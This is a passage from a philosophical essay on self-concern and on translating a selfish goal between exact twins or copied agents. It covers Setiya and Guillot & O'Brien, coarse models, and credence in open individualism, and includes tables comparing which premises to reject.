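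This result counts more against morality than against selfishness. We expect a moral theory to let people justify their acts to those who suffer from them. The occupant of B can tell its twin, "You would have taken the coin too", but can't give the twin a reason to be glad about it, which an egoist probably never expected to do.

### Self-concern without selfishness

Universalizability permits reasons that refer to oneself, but it doesn't show that there are any. In *Self Matters*, Guillot and O'Brien (2023) defend such reasons against a sceptical argument by Kieran Setiya. They begin with a drug trial in which one of ten participants took a new drug and the rest took a placebo. Halfway through, the scientists discover that the drug will very probably paralyse whoever took it. You feel sorry for that person, and then you learn that it is you.

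The group goal cannot represent the change in your attitude. If you know that the outcome is (0, 3) and then learn that you are in B, the average stays at 1.5.

Setiya accepts that people react in this way but doubts that being *me* is a reason for it. In Guillot and O'Brien's reconstruction, he holds that I think of myself as "me" because I know myself in a special way. For instance, I know my beliefs and the position of my limbs without inferring them. Any special importance of first-person thoughts would have to come from that relation, and he doubts that knowing someone directly is a reason to care more about her. My humanity is a reason to care about me, but everyone else's is an equally good reason to care about them. Setiya therefore attributes self-concern to self-love, which is permissible, as loving any other human being is, but not required.

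Guillot and O'Brien answer that I not only know myself in a special way but also act in a special way, because what I change immediately when I act is me. Setiya had anticipated this and replied that it makes me valuable to myself only as a tool. They think he has misdescribed ordinary action. Someone who typed by moving her paralysed hand with her other hand would be using the paralysed hand as a tool, but she doesn't use her working hand like that. Nor does an agent normally compare herself with other instruments and choose herself as the best one. She sets the ends, and valuing anything presupposes some respect for the valuer, just as an Olympic champion can't coherently treasure a gold medal while having no faith in the judges.

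The resulting reasons are reflexive, and everyone has them in their own case. This is the same equivariant structure as before, but now there is an argument that the reasons exist. That argument is less secure for twins. If the occupant of B treats its decision as settling what both occupants do, its choice moves two bodies, and it isn't obvious that only one of them is "me". The answer depends largely on how strictly one reads "immediately".

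Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish a selfish goal. Following Richard Wollheim, Guillot and O'Brien distinguish self-concern from egoism. My future matters to me differently from yours, but it need not matter more. In Wollheim's example, I insure my own house against fire, but this doesn't mean I would rather yours burned down. A utility function represents only comparisons between outcomes and lotteries. If self-concern makes (0, 3) matter differently to B's occupant without ranking it below (3, 0), the group goal is compatible with self-concern. To rank (3, 0) higher, the occupant needs a further preference for its own benefit, which Guillot and O'Brien treat separately. They do say in a note that their account makes concern for one's own wellbeing rational, but they leave the argument for future work.

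### Strangers who look like twins

Everything so far assumes that the twins are exact. But an agent can only identify twins using its model, and a crude model can represent people who have little in common as identical.

Suppose an agent's model of a town with a thousand residents records only the coins in their trays and assumes that they all behave by the same rules. If the model leaves the agent's own position open, all the residents are identical to it, and its goal becomes the average over a thousand trays. If the agent then learns its own address, the symmetry disappears and it cares only about itself again, even though the residents and their coins haven't changed. The agent's concern for the others came from its ignorance of its position, which seems a poor basis for concern.

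The agent may also have a reason to stay ignorant. In the two-room case, suppose it expects an offer to give up one coin so that the other occupant gets three. Accepting is worth 1 by the group goal. If the agent knows that learning more detail would change its goal to b and make it refuse, it would now pay up to two coins from its own tray to avoid learning that detail.

The best reply is that the symmetry premise should concern what the agent believes, not what its model happens to omit. A model without addresses is not a theory that nobody has an address. An agent that suspects there are differences can spread its probability over several models, as de Blanc expected. If p is the probability that the other occupant is an exact twin, mixing (b + c)/2 with b gives the goal

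(1 − p/2) · b + (p/2) · c

and it gives up a coin only if the other occupant gains more than (2 − p)/p.

| Probability of an exact twin | Gain that would justify giving up one coin |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1 |
| 0.5 | more than 3 |
| 0.1 | more than 19 |
| 0.01 | more than 199 |

This also weakens the sacrifice objection. The agent has to be more than 99.5% sure that its twin is exact before it will give up one coin so that the twin gains 1.01. Because p can change gradually with evidence, the agent's concern for its twin need not vanish the moment it opens a directory.

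The principle about refined models that McFadzean uses against egoists supports the reply. A better model might show that two agents share a feature thought to be unique to one, but it might equally reveal a difference between two agents that now look identical.

The drawback of this defence is that the requirement rarely has much effect. Two copies of a program in rooms at different temperatures are not exact twins if temperature is part of the model. For ordinary people p is practically zero, so the argument gives them no reason to be less selfish.

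Averaging also causes a problem for competitive agents, because it reduces b − c to zero. If two copies of a program play rock-paper-scissors, and a tie counts as half a win, averaging leaves neither with a reason to prefer any strategy. No other invariant goal would help, so the problem comes from the uncentred premise rather than from averaging. A designer who wants copies to compete should store the goal as "I win" and accept that the copies will prefer different outcomes.

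### Concern for others without symmetry

A 2026 forum post, *An analysis of decision-making under uncertainty about personal identity*, derives concern for others in a way that avoids the problem of coarse models. The post calls its proposal "Eternalized Expected Utility" and presents it as speculative. The argument starts from two views of the self. On *closed individualism*, I am one bounded subject, and other people's experiences are not mine. On *open individualism*, there is in some sense a single subject, present in everyone. The post argues that I could not learn from any experience which view is true, so I can't rationally give open individualism a probability of zero. Other people's suffering might then be suffering I will undergo, and even a purely selfish agent should take it into account.

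This proposal doesn't require the others to be similar to the agent. If q is the agent's credence in open individualism, a simple version of the proposal values (b, c) at b on the closed view and b + c on the open view, so the overall value is b + qc. A twin and a stranger both get weight q, with or without a street directory.

| | Orbit averaging | Uncertainty about identity |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Exact twins | Every sentient being |
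| Weight relative to oneself | Equal | The credence q |
| Effect of learning how others differ | Can end the concern | None |
| What an egoist could deny | That goals must be uncentred | That open individualism deserves any serious credence |

The post describes its result as a constraint on extreme exploitation, not as altruism, but on this simple calculation the result is stronger. With q at 1%, the agent should give up a coin whenever doing so would provide one coin each to 101 other people. In a world of billions, most of its important choices would depend on other people's interests.

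The argument for taking q seriously is weaker than the one for averaging. The post argues that a rational agent can't be certain of its own permanent absence, because no subject will ever be able to observe it. But we can be confident about things nobody will observe, such as the existence of rocks after the last observer has died. And even if the agent can't be certain, q could still be too small to matter. The argument is also in tension with the post's starting point, reductionism, which holds that personal identity is nothing over and above physical, psychological or functional relations. If reductionism is true, an agent that knows all those relations has no further fact to be uncertain about, so the calculation can't begin unless the agent doubts reductionism itself.

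### Which premise to give up

An agent that already has a selfish goal can reject the uncentred premise more easily than the others, because it can do so coherently while accepting that its twin is exactly like it. But a designer choosing a goal for agents that will be copied has reason to keep the premise, as long as the copies are meant to cooperate and the translation happens before they learn who they are.

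| Premise rejected | Who would reject it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| None | A designer who wants copies to share a stable goal | The twins adopt the group goal, and one may have to sacrifice coins for the other |
| Structure only | Someone who thinks that a label such as "B" carries the programmer's intention | Both occupants can have the goal "coins in room B", so C's occupant works for B's |
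| Uncentred outcomes | The egoist whom Sidgwick could not refute, or anyone who takes the way out that Pettit describes | Each twin keeps its selfish goal, and they can come into conflict |
| Symmetry of the model | Someone who believes that real agents always differ in some detail | The argument doesn't apply, and the goal stays selfish if the agent can tell which description fits it |
| A single resulting goal | Someone who would draw lots or keep a set of translations | The agent may serve the wrong tray, or may be unable to rank its options |
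| Linearity | Someone who cares how evenly the twins' coins are divided | Other invariant goals become available, such as the minimum, but none favours the agent's own tray |
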